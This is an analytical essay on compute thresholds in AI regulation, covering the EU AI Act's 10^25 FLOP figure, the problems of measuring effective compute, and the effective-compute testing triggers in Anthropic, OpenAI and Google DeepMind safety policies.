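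Heim and Koessler described a dilemma for regulators, since lowering the threshold to keep the level of capability constant also brings in developers with less money. They estimated that renting chips for 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. At that price, a run at the fixed-level threshold of 1.1 × 10^24 costs about $800,000, and one at 2.8 × 10^23 costs about $200,000. Many university departments and small startups could pay that, and falling chip prices are lowering the cost further. The systemic-risk duties might then cost more than the training. A run at the frontier-relative threshold of 1.6 × 10^26 would cost over $100 million in chip rental at the same price.

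Heim and Koessler's other main reason for raising the threshold, that society may adapt to a given capability, is the strongest argument against a fixed level and also the hardest to check. Society adapts only when people take steps such as patching software or screening orders for dangerous biological material, and the time this takes varies by threat. Erben and colleagues, in their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, propose a more concrete test, which is to raise the threshold if evaluations keep finding that the models above it are low-risk. This is sensible, but developers of models below the threshold have no duty to run the same evaluations, so a regulator who relies on the test will find out when the threshold is too low but may not find out when it is too high.

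### The recommendation of 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU's threshold follow the frontier. They would raise it to 10^26 FLOP to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They advise against tying it to a fixed level of capability, which becomes harder each year as methods improve. They think the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP catches too many models, including some from the previous generation that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission has not adopted these outside experts' recommendations.

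Raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would fit the aim of tracking the frontier quite well. When EU legislators reached their political agreement in December 2023, the largest known training run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was about a fifth of that. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A fifth of that is 9.2 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would have roughly restored the original ratio.

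The study's argument assumes that training compute grows faster than algorithmic efficiency, which it calls highly uncertain. The newer estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of 6 each year contradicts this assumption. Erben and colleagues say that if efficiency gains outpaced compute growth, regulators might have to lower the threshold instead, and might need an extra condition, such as a development date, to exclude old models.

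That concession seems larger than their aim requires. If every developer improves at the same speed, the leaders still have the largest runs. A frontier-relative raw count fails when a few developers have much better training recipes than the rest and reach the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute used in the largest run. Erben and colleagues' other concern is more serious. Developers might keep the same base models and improve them through post-training that uses little compute, so operation counts would no longer distinguish the leading models. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

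They would deal with small models that catch up by using other legal tools first, lowering the threshold only as a last resort. In the EU, the obvious tool is the Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold, which it would have to use more often each year as methods improved.

Erben and colleagues want two reviews a year, covering the number of models above the threshold, recent gains in capability, and evidence on efficiency. At fourfold yearly growth the largest run doubles in six months, so the regulator has to allow for that growth when setting the threshold. For example, if the largest run is now 5 × 10^26 and the regulator wants the threshold to be a tenth of the largest run, it should choose a number nearer 10^26 than 5 × 10^25 so that the threshold holds until the next review. Regulators could also publish the range they expect for later thresholds, because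 a training run usually takes two to six months and its developer needs to know which rules will apply at the end. The body of the study leans towards a permanent expert office that watches the trends continuously, since a committee that meets only occasionally may miss them.

The study says 10^25 may be reasonable, depending on what regulators want, and that they should decide whether the goal is to learn "what is coming down the pipeline" or to cover every model at a certain level. Its recommendation of 10^26 is therefore good advice for a regulator who has already chosen to follow the frontier, but the only reason the study gives for that choice is the limit on what a regulator can supervise.

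### How many models each threshold covers

Those limits depend on the number of models. Epoch AI searched public releases and benchmark leaderboards in mid-2025 and found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and 22 more that might have been. Only two had estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the Claude figure is speculative. Developers publish so little that Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It worked some of the others out from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Eight models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, so as many as ten models could have been above 10^26.

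Kumar and Manning forecast these numbers in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the world's total AI computation would grow about 4.1 times a year, and assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models they release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

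| Year | Above 10^25, total by year's end | Above 10^26, total by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's count of 33 in mid-2025 is close to the midpoint between the forecast's 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. This only weakly confirms the forecast, because Kumar and Manning built it on Epoch AI's data and published it in April 2025, when by their own account about 30 such models already existed. The two models above 10^26 in mid-2025 are also compatible with the forecast of seven by the end of the year. Kumar and Manning report that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023,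 but they had fitted it to those years.

There is less public evidence for 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The median is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both estimates rely largely on the same database. Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions made from it as one, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models. The Joint Research Centre study's projections for the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP are much less certain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models across three dates up to August 2026.

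Based on these numbers, 10^26 would probably meet the study's target of 10 to 20 models only briefly. In mid-2025 it would have covered two known models. If the forecast is right, about 17 new models will cross 10^26 during 2026, followed by about 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. The EU would then have to raise the threshold again in about a year.

The forecast number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is much steadier, with a median of 14 to 16 models each year from 2025. The actual counts have varied more, at 7, 19, 16 and 11 from 2020 to 2023, because a single unusually large run can push many other models out of range.

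Lowering the FLOP threshold would bring in far more models. Kumar and Manning count 4 notable models above 10^25 FLOP as of the end of 2023, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025, only 156 of which it considered notable. Many of them were trained with old methods and never reached the capability that worried legislators in 2024, so an effective-compute threshold would leave them out.

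These totals all differ from the number of models a regulator would supervise. Some models are available only in China, for instance, and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

### The dispute over updating the EU number

Several governments and experts have pressed the Commission to update the threshold, which Article 51(3) requires it to keep current. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published in July by the regulatory news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets a developer rebut the presumption, so they presumably wanted a more workable procedure. The Commission planned to brief member states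 at the European AI Board on 18 September 2025, and preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

Cost is another reason to raise the threshold, besides the one Erben and colleagues give. On Epoch AI's low-precision estimates, the French company Mistral trained Mistral Large with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and Mistral Large 2 with 2.1 × 10^25. Both exceed the present threshold, and a threshold of 10^26 would exempt them. But a government that only wanted to spare smaller companies could set lighter duties or add a revenue condition like California's without changing the threshold.

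Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold. Tens of models were set to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months, roughly as Kumar and Manning had forecast. The rules were due to become enforceable that August, with a threshold that reflected 2023 technology. Bertuzzi described a tension between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable law.

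According to the summary in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* guide, the July 2026 regulation amending the AI Act dealt mainly with other matters. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in late 2026.

Almost everyone who calls the threshold outdated wants to raise it. Those who want it to follow a fixed level of capability, as *The Closing Window* does, also call it outdated but want to lower it. A duty merely to update the threshold doesn't tell the Commission whether to raise or lower it.

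### What Article 3(64) supports

Article 3(64) gives no date for its comparison with the most advanced models, so the natural reading is that the comparison changes as models advance, and a model that only matches the leading models of 2024 no longer qualifies in 2026. Heim and Koessler read it this way, and Article 51(3) supports this reading because it refers to the state of the art, which also changes over time.

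The frontier reading also better explains why Article 51(3) mentions hardware efficiency, a reference Heim and Koessler suspect is a mistake. Cheaper computation is no reason to change a threshold tied to a fixed level of capability, but it lets the leading developers afford larger training runs, so a threshold meant to mark the frontier has to rise.

Algorithmic improvement, the other example in Article 51(3), fits a fixed level better. Recital 111 also offers some support for a fixed level, since it ties the operation count to the state of the art when the Act came into force. Erben and colleagues likewise think legislators probably chose 10^25 to match the most advanced models at the time of drafting. A defender of the fixed level can add that these duties exist to reduce systemic risk, so it would be strange to lift them for a model that could help someone attack a power grid just because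 a competitor released a better one.

The wording of Article 3(64) better fits a threshold that follows the frontier, since a fixed level would need a date that the article doesn't give. But a fixed level better suits the purpose of the duties, at least for dangers that don't fade as better models appear. The Commission can defend either choice. It can also leave the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but that would not track either the frontier or a fixed level of capability for long.

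### The decision that would settle it

The European Parliament and the Council could settle this question by adding a few words to Article 3(64). If they defined high-impact capabilities by the most advanced models on 1 August 2024, the Commission would have to keep lowering the raw FLOP threshold, or replace it with effective compute or an equivalent-performance clause. If they defined them by the most advanced models released in the past year, the Commission would raise the raw threshold regularly and would gain little from a multiplier.

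If the threshold followed the frontier, legislators would also have to decide what happens to a model that others overtake. Under a strict frontier rule, its developer could drop the duties while millions of people still used the model. Legislators could instead keep the duties in place for as long as the model is on the market, so that the rising threshold applied only to new models.

California's legislators have mostly settled this question in favor of the frontier. They told the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier of AI development, so its yearly recommendations should normally raise the threshold above 10^26 FLOP. A model trained in 2026 that matches the leaders of 2024 with a tenth of their compute is outside the law by design, and Californians who think such a model is still dangerous would need a different rule to cover it.

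## Whether effective compute can be measured well enough for a legal duty

A legislature that wants to hold developers to a fixed level of capability has the most to gain from effective compute, but its law would need a method for measuring the efficiency multiplier. The method has five steps:

1. Fix a baseline recipe, such as a published training method from 2024.
2. Choose a measure of performance and the rules for testing.
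3. Train baseline models of several sizes and plot their performance against their operation counts.
4. Find the number of operations at which the baseline would match the new model.
5. Divide that number by the operations the developer actually used.

Step 5 is simple arithmetic, but steps 1 to 4 all involve choices, some of which can change the result by a factor of two or more.

### The baseline curve

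The law would have to freeze the whole baseline recipe, including the architecture, the training algorithm, its settings and the training data. Data makes a large difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in training efficiency, while the creators of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Better data would raise a developer's effective-compute multiplier if the baseline had to use the old text, but not if it could use today's text.

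Whoever trains the baseline also has to tune it well, because a badly tuned baseline needs more operations, which raises every developer's multiplier. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up transformers with stochastic gradient descent, an older training algorithm, except in small batches. Another group found that stochastic gradient descent almost matched the standard algorithm when given the right settings.

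A regulator could afford small baseline runs. At Heim and Koessler's prices, runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations would together cost less than $800,000 in chips, but a run of 10^26 would cost $70 million. A regulator who stopped at 10^24 would have to extrapolate the baseline curve by a factor of 100 to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

If the measure is loss, researchers usually extend the curve with a power law:

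L − L₀ = a × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, L₀ is the part that no amount of training would remove, a is a constant, and α describes how fast the rest falls as training compute C grows. Gundlach and colleagues estimated α at 0.093, close to an earlier study's range of 0.092 to 0.106. Another study, which used different data and split text into tokens differently, estimated it at 0.154.

Suppose the new model's removable loss, L − L₀, is 35 percent lower than that of a baseline run of 10^24 operations. With an α of 0.092, the baseline would need 10^26 operations to match it. With 0.106 it would need 5.8 × 10^25, and with 0.154 only 1.6 × 10^25. A regulator could estimate α from its own baseline runs, so its uncertainty should be smaller than this range. But even the difference between 0.092 and 0.106 changes the estimate of effective compute by a factor of almost two.

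Using a real model as the reference would avoid the extrapolation. That is feasible for the EU threshold, because developers had probably trained about 20 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2024. Kumar and Manning estimate that none had exceeded 10^26, so a 2024 reference model for the American threshold would have to be hypothetical.

### One model, two benchmarks

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and testers measure its multiplier on two benchmarks. The 2024 recipe would have needed 3 times as many operations to match the model on a test of general knowledge, and 12 times as many on a programming test. The model's effective compute is then 6 × 10^25 operations by the first test, which is below a threshold of 10^26, and 2.4 × 10^26 by the second, which is above it, even though the testers made no mistake.

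The model is covered only if its multiplier exceeds 5. The geometric mean of 3 and 12 is 6, which gives an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold. If the regulator adds another knowledge test, also with a multiplier of 3, the mean falls to about 4.8 and the effective compute to 9.5 × 10^25, so the model becomes exempt even though it hasn't changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their combined scale of benchmarks, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight.

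A fourfold difference is larger than the average gap Mertens and colleagues found between a knowledge test and hard mathematics, but individual models can have larger gaps than the average. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and that several did worse than predicted on an image benchmark.

Measuring performance by loss would remove the choice between benchmarks, and loss changes more smoothly with compute. But loss depends on the test text, and it can miss the gains that worry regulators. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

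### Saturated benchmarks

Epoch AI reports that benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum.

The multiplier becomes unreliable before a model scores 100 percent. Ho and colleagues assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. On such a curve, going from 97 to 98 percent takes about as much extra capability as going from 50 to 60 percent. On WinoGrande, the common-sense test they use to fix their scale, that one-point gain corresponds to about 12 times more training compute by their average estimate. Random variation between test runs could easily produce a one-point difference.

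If the new model answers every question correctly, the procedure gives only a lower limit on its effective compute, because any sufficiently large baseline model would match it. Errors in the answer key can also put the highest achievable score below 100 percent.

Switching to a harder test can make the baseline scores too low to be useful. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, scored 78 percent on a mock mathematics competition but 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder set. Small baseline models would score close to zero on FrontierMath, so the curve would have no slope to extrapolate. Testers need a benchmark on which both the new model and the affordable baseline runs get middling scores, and such benchmarks become harder to find as the gap between the two grows.

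### Prompts, tools and versions

Testers also have to decide which version of the model to test and how much help to give it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training improves a model about as much as using 10 times the pre-training compute would, but makes its answers much longer and more expensive. If the 2024 baseline has no such training, the multiplier includes the whole gain. If the law lets testers give the baseline the same reasoning training, most of the gain drops out of the multiplier.

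A legislature can settle these questions by choosing rules. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose having models reason step by step without worked examples and averaging three runs on most question sets. For programming tasks, they propose giving models a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool. Rules like these make results repeatable, but the figure then describes the model under those conditions, and a determined attacker may get better performance from it.

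### Multipliers that change with scale

A single multiplier for a recipe is accurate only if the recipe is better by the same factor at every training size, and the earlier comparison of the LSTM with the transformer casts doubt on that. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9 times at a fairly high loss, 29 times at a lower loss, and about 77 times when extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2017.

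A developer may struggle to know in advance whether the law will cover a model. Small test runs might indicate a multiplier of 3, while the full run might have a multiplier of 12. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement that depends on scale can look modest, or even harmful, in small experiments.

The same experiments are more encouraging about ordinary improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components back into a modern transformer, its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate. Together, all the post-2017 changes they tested gave less than a tenfold efficiency gain, which was nearly the same at every size. If the baseline is a 2024 transformer and later improvements are of this kind, small runs should predict the multiplier reasonably well. But the experiments were tiny by today's standards and did not cover reinforcement learning or changes since 2023.

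A regulator could not publish a multiplier for each known technique and let developers multiply them together, because the product can overstate the combined gain. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

Whether a measurement shows any progress can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The multiplier for these models grows about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM but stays at 2 relative to ordinary transformers. A law that uses an old baseline could therefore count large yearly gains that give no developer an advantage over current methods.

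### The Joint Research Centre's capability score

Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal is the closest the EU has to an official measure of capability, although the Commission has not endorsed it. The proposal replaces the baseline curve with a single reference model.

The six suggested benchmarks are MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which test longer work on software and machine learning. The worked example uses the first four benchmarks and 33 models.

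The calculation starts with a table of scores. For each benchmark, they subtract the average score and divide by the spread, so that no test counts for more because its scores vary more. They then use only the first of the combinations that principal component analysis finds, which they interpret as general capability. In the example, with scores written as fractions, it comes to

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

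After Hobbhahn and colleagues adjust for the spread of the scores, the four benchmarks have almost equal weights, between 23 and 26 percent. They say a plain average would probably give a similar ranking. The weighted sum accounts for 69 percent of the variation among the models, so it leaves out nearly a third.

GPT-4o, used as an example of a reference model, sets the threshold at 0.993. Mistral Large scores 0.942, just below the threshold, and would have crossed it with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond.

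Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking by adding random errors to the scores, typically 2.5 points in size. By their measure of agreement, only about 9 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. The method is robust, as they say, for ranking models in general. But errors of that size are larger than Mistral's margin on GPQA Diamond, and a company near the threshold cares about its own place much more than the rest of the ranking.

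The example also shows that the rankings depend heavily on careful testing. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3 percent on the hardest MATH problems, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. That score may be a statistical estimate used to fill in a missing entry. The paper describes the exercise as a proof of concept and says that a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

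They would treat a benchmark as saturated and drop it once the three best models scored within one percentage point of its maximum, and they thought HumanEval might already be saturated in May 2025. By July 2025 they considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o. Because the reference model would get stronger with each six-monthly update, their measure would suit a threshold that follows the frontier. A law with a fixed threshold would have to keep the same reference model and have it run on each new set of tests.

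### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which updates Ho and colleagues' scale and draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several of them, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same one. Google DeepMind funded the original research, but Epoch AI owns and runs the index.

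Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch says a value means nothing by itself. Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly without the model being retested. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. Specialised models can score low despite being very good in their own field, and models trained for the benchmarks can score too high.

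The index is harder to explain to a court or a regulator than a test with an everyday meaning, such as the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the index as covering more skills but being less interpretable. The two are related, since Ho and colleagues' capability score explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

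*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, offers a modest check on Epoch AI's index. Its first two findings kept the same direction when it used Artificial Analysis's index instead. But the two indices could still put a particular model on different sides of a threshold.

Converting an index value into effective compute again requires a baseline. It also requires k, which measures how much extra compute helps and differed among the three families of Llama models. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations scores 0.3 units higher on the index than the baseline recipe would with the same compute. That difference equals about one year of progress in recipes.

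| Models used to estimate k | k | Multiplier | Effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5.3 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6.0 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 12 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

Under a 10^26 threshold, the model is exempt if the baseline behaves like Llama 2 and covered if the baseline behaves like any of the others. Llama 3.1 would be the natural choice for a 2024 baseline, because Meta released it that year in several sizes, but Ho and colleagues trust its k the least and could not explain why it was so low.

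### The comparison with economic statistics

Defenders of effective compute can reply that governments already rely on constructed indices. Pensions rise with a price index that depends on which goods statisticians include in the basket, even though there is no single correct basket. Heim and Koessler similarly compare a future measure of effective compute, based on "a nominal basket of benchmarks", to GDP per capita.

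A law needs one official method of measuring effective compute that gives everyone the same answer. The method doesn't have to find the true multiplier for converting raw FLOP into effective compute, if one exists. A legislature could choose a baseline and a basket, as is done for a price index.

If a price index is wrong by 1 percent, pensions are wrong by 1 percent, but a developer whose model is near the threshold could gain or lose a whole set of duties because of a slight error in a multiplier. Statistical offices also collect the prices themselves, whereas a developer would usually run the tests that decide whether the duties apply to it.

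Heim and Koessler warn that effective compute can be mistaken for a complete measure of risk because it combines compute and capability. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model below the frontier on general tests may still help someone carry out a cyberattack. He recommends separate safety benchmarks alongside the capability measure. Even a precise index would therefore measure only general ability.

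### How accurate a legal threshold has to be

The accuracy needed depends on how far a model is from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 effective operations and officials know only that the multiplier is between 3 and 12. They can still be confident that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 raw operations is above the threshold and that one trained with 5 × 10^24 is below it. They can't classify models with raw counts between about 8 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25.

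If the official method gave a multiplier of 5 with an error of at most 25 percent either way, the doubtful range would shrink to between 1.6 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could plan for that by making its training run a little smaller or accepting the duties, so an error of about 25 percent seems a reasonable target for a legal threshold. A fourfold error would leave developers uncertain over a range equal to about a year's growth in the largest training runs.

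Current methods are well short of this target. The choice of Llama family changes the multiplier by a factor of 2.7, and the choice of benchmark or the extrapolation of the baseline can each change it by a further factor of about 1.5 or 2. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on Ho and colleagues' scale, a factor of only 3.3 in compute, so a measure with a fourfold error could not reliably tell the best model from the tenth.

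Vanschoren notes that classifying too many models burdens small developers in particular, while classifying too few leaves serious dangers unaddressed. A duty that starts before training makes the accuracy target harder to meet, because it requires a forecast of the multiplier about as accurate as the measurement. Even for the raw count, Erben and colleagues think the EU needs to clarify when a developer is reasonably certain that a model will exceed the threshold.

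A fairly cheap trial would show how far the official method is from 25 percent. Several laboratories could independently measure the same open model's multiplier using the same written protocol. If their results differed by a factor of two, the protocol would not be ready for a threshold. Even if the results agreed, a legislature would still have to decide whether the protocol measured the right abilities.

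## Effective-compute triggers in developers' own safety policies

Some developers have already used effective compute to judge when a model had improved enough since its last safety tests to need new ones, though not to decide who has legal duties. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) identifies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the three companies that had published detailed safety policies before the 2024 Seoul AI summit, where sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks. All three companies started with a trigger in effective compute, and each chose a different number.

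### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools around a model. Effective compute meant, roughly, the compute needed to produce the same model without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning methods. Anthropic planned to estimate this from how capabilities grew with scale, for example from a model's loss on a test set.

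Anthropic based the fourfold interval between tests on the safety buffer it wanted. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that had only just set off the warning would still need about six times more effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be inside the buffer. Anthropic could even mistake a sixfold increase for a fourfold one without overshooting, although that would leave no room for training that continued during the tests.

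A raw count would have been less safe for this purpose. Suppose a company tests a model trained with 10^25 operations and then finds a recipe that is twice as efficient. If it waits for a fourfold increase in raw compute, it tests again at 4 × 10^25 operations, when effective compute has already grown eightfold and exceeded the buffer. Counting effective compute would trigger that test at 2 × 10^25 operations.

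Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model set off the warning before the company had the stronger protections required at the next level, such as better security against theft. It also suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute.

### The second version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, kept the factor of four but used it differently, in a quick preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky domains had improved at least as much as would be expected from a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the officer in charge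 of the policy decided otherwise.

Anthropic also redefined effective compute. A pretrained model now had K times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performed as well as the baseline would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the method "an open research question" and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric.

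The new definition covered only pretrained models. Anthropic measured later improvements in calendar time because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. This is probably the policy's most useful lesson for legislators. Even with full access to its own models, data and recipes, the company could not include better prompting, tools and fine-tuning in the same multiplier as pretraining. A legal threshold would need to include them, because so much of the recent progress came after pretraining.

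Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to run tests often instead of improving them. It also dropped the fixed sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes its review of the first year, which lists a few lapses. The company finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer and relied instead on observation and rough predictions. The review gives no multiplier for any model. It also doesn't mention any test triggered by a fourfold increase, or any model that went untested because its increase was smaller. Outsiders can understand a missed deadline, but they would need figures missing from the review to check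 whether Anthropic respected the fourfold limit.

### Larger consequences in the 2024 policy

In 2024, Anthropic also used effective compute for two higher-stakes purposes than scheduling tests. If a model required stronger security than the company had, Anthropic would pause the pre-training of any new model with comparable capabilities, defined as at least as much effective compute as the first model. This resembles a legal threshold more closely than the fourfold trigger, since a small error in estimating effective compute could stop an expensive training run or let it continue.

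The other use was in a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic would consider the speed-up dramatic if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it normally did in two. To find the normal rate it multiplied three yearly factors:

4.2 (more compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35

Two years of normal growth are therefore 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The middle factor came from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, whose confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 6.3. Because the formula squares this factor, the threshold would be an increase of about 500 times at 1.8 and about 6,300 times at 6.3. The post-training factor was only an informal estimate, so the true range is wider still.

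### The rewrite of 2026

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 still had the fourfold trigger and the six-month limit. Neither is in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy sets no numerical threshold for either condition.

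Anthropic probably removed the trigger in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. The changelog mentions no such change in the smaller updates since then. It gives no reason for the removal and refers readers to a separate post for the thinking behind the rewrite. Anthropic does explain a related choice, saying it found that listing specific controls for future capability levels was too rigid. It now prefers to describe the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make.

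Anthropic had begun to rely on judgement before the rewrite. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then it found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a research-automation threshold, and it called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like".

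Anthropic's current policy uses effective compute only as an illustration. Anthropic now asks whether AI has doubled the rate of progress in overall capabilities. A footnote explains that if a normal year brings 3 times more compute and 3 times better algorithms, the "effective scaleup" is 9, and a year at double speed would bring something like 81. In the July changelog, Anthropic concedes that the doubling threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

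Anthropic also recommends rules for the whole industry in the same document. It thinks outside bodies should decide which developers have to provide risk analyses and should try to spare smaller companies. It doesn't propose a raw or effective compute threshold for that decision.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's draft of December 2023 reportedly had the shortest interval, with tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Those tests would have taken some work. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company planned to fine-tune versions of each model for the danger in question, so that it would see the worst case it knew of. (The draft also mentions a twofold gain in compute efficiency, which is a separate matter. A model that could find and confirm such a gain on its own would have reached the highest risk level for autonomy.)

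By April 2025 OpenAI had organised testing around releases. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it measures tracked capabilities with each deployment the policy covers, and also runs tests during development. It explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training", which lets it release better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper checks. This is a good reason to distrust any trigger that mainly follows the growth of training runs. An effective-compute trigger would catch these gains only if the developer measured them on the finished model, which Anthropic's 2024 definition did not call for.

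OpenAI deals with legal compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework. The company writes that the compliance framework depends on specific legal thresholds and that the Preparedness Framework does not. OpenAI therefore uses criteria other than the statutory compute count to decide which risks to examine.

Google DeepMind set the longest interval. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model reached a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a severe risk. The post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* points out that the company did not commit to this schedule. It also gives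 the planned safety buffer as at least sixfold. A buffer of exactly sixfold would equal the testing interval, so any underestimate of a model's growth could let it pass a critical level between tests.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind was using "alert thresholds" to flag models for assessment. The main changes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* were an added set of lower capability levels, so that assessment starts earlier, and a higher security standard for misuse risks.

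### How often the triggers would have fired

To compare the intervals, the table shows how long effective compute would take to grow by each factor at 35 times a year, Anthropic's estimate of the normal rate of progress, and at about 12 times a year, which leaves out post-training.

| Increase that triggers a test | Developer | All gains, 35 times a year | Without post-training, 12 times a year |
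| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | OpenAI, 2023 draft | 2.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 4 times | Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | 4.7 months | 6.7 months |
| 6 times | Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6.0 months | 8.7 months |

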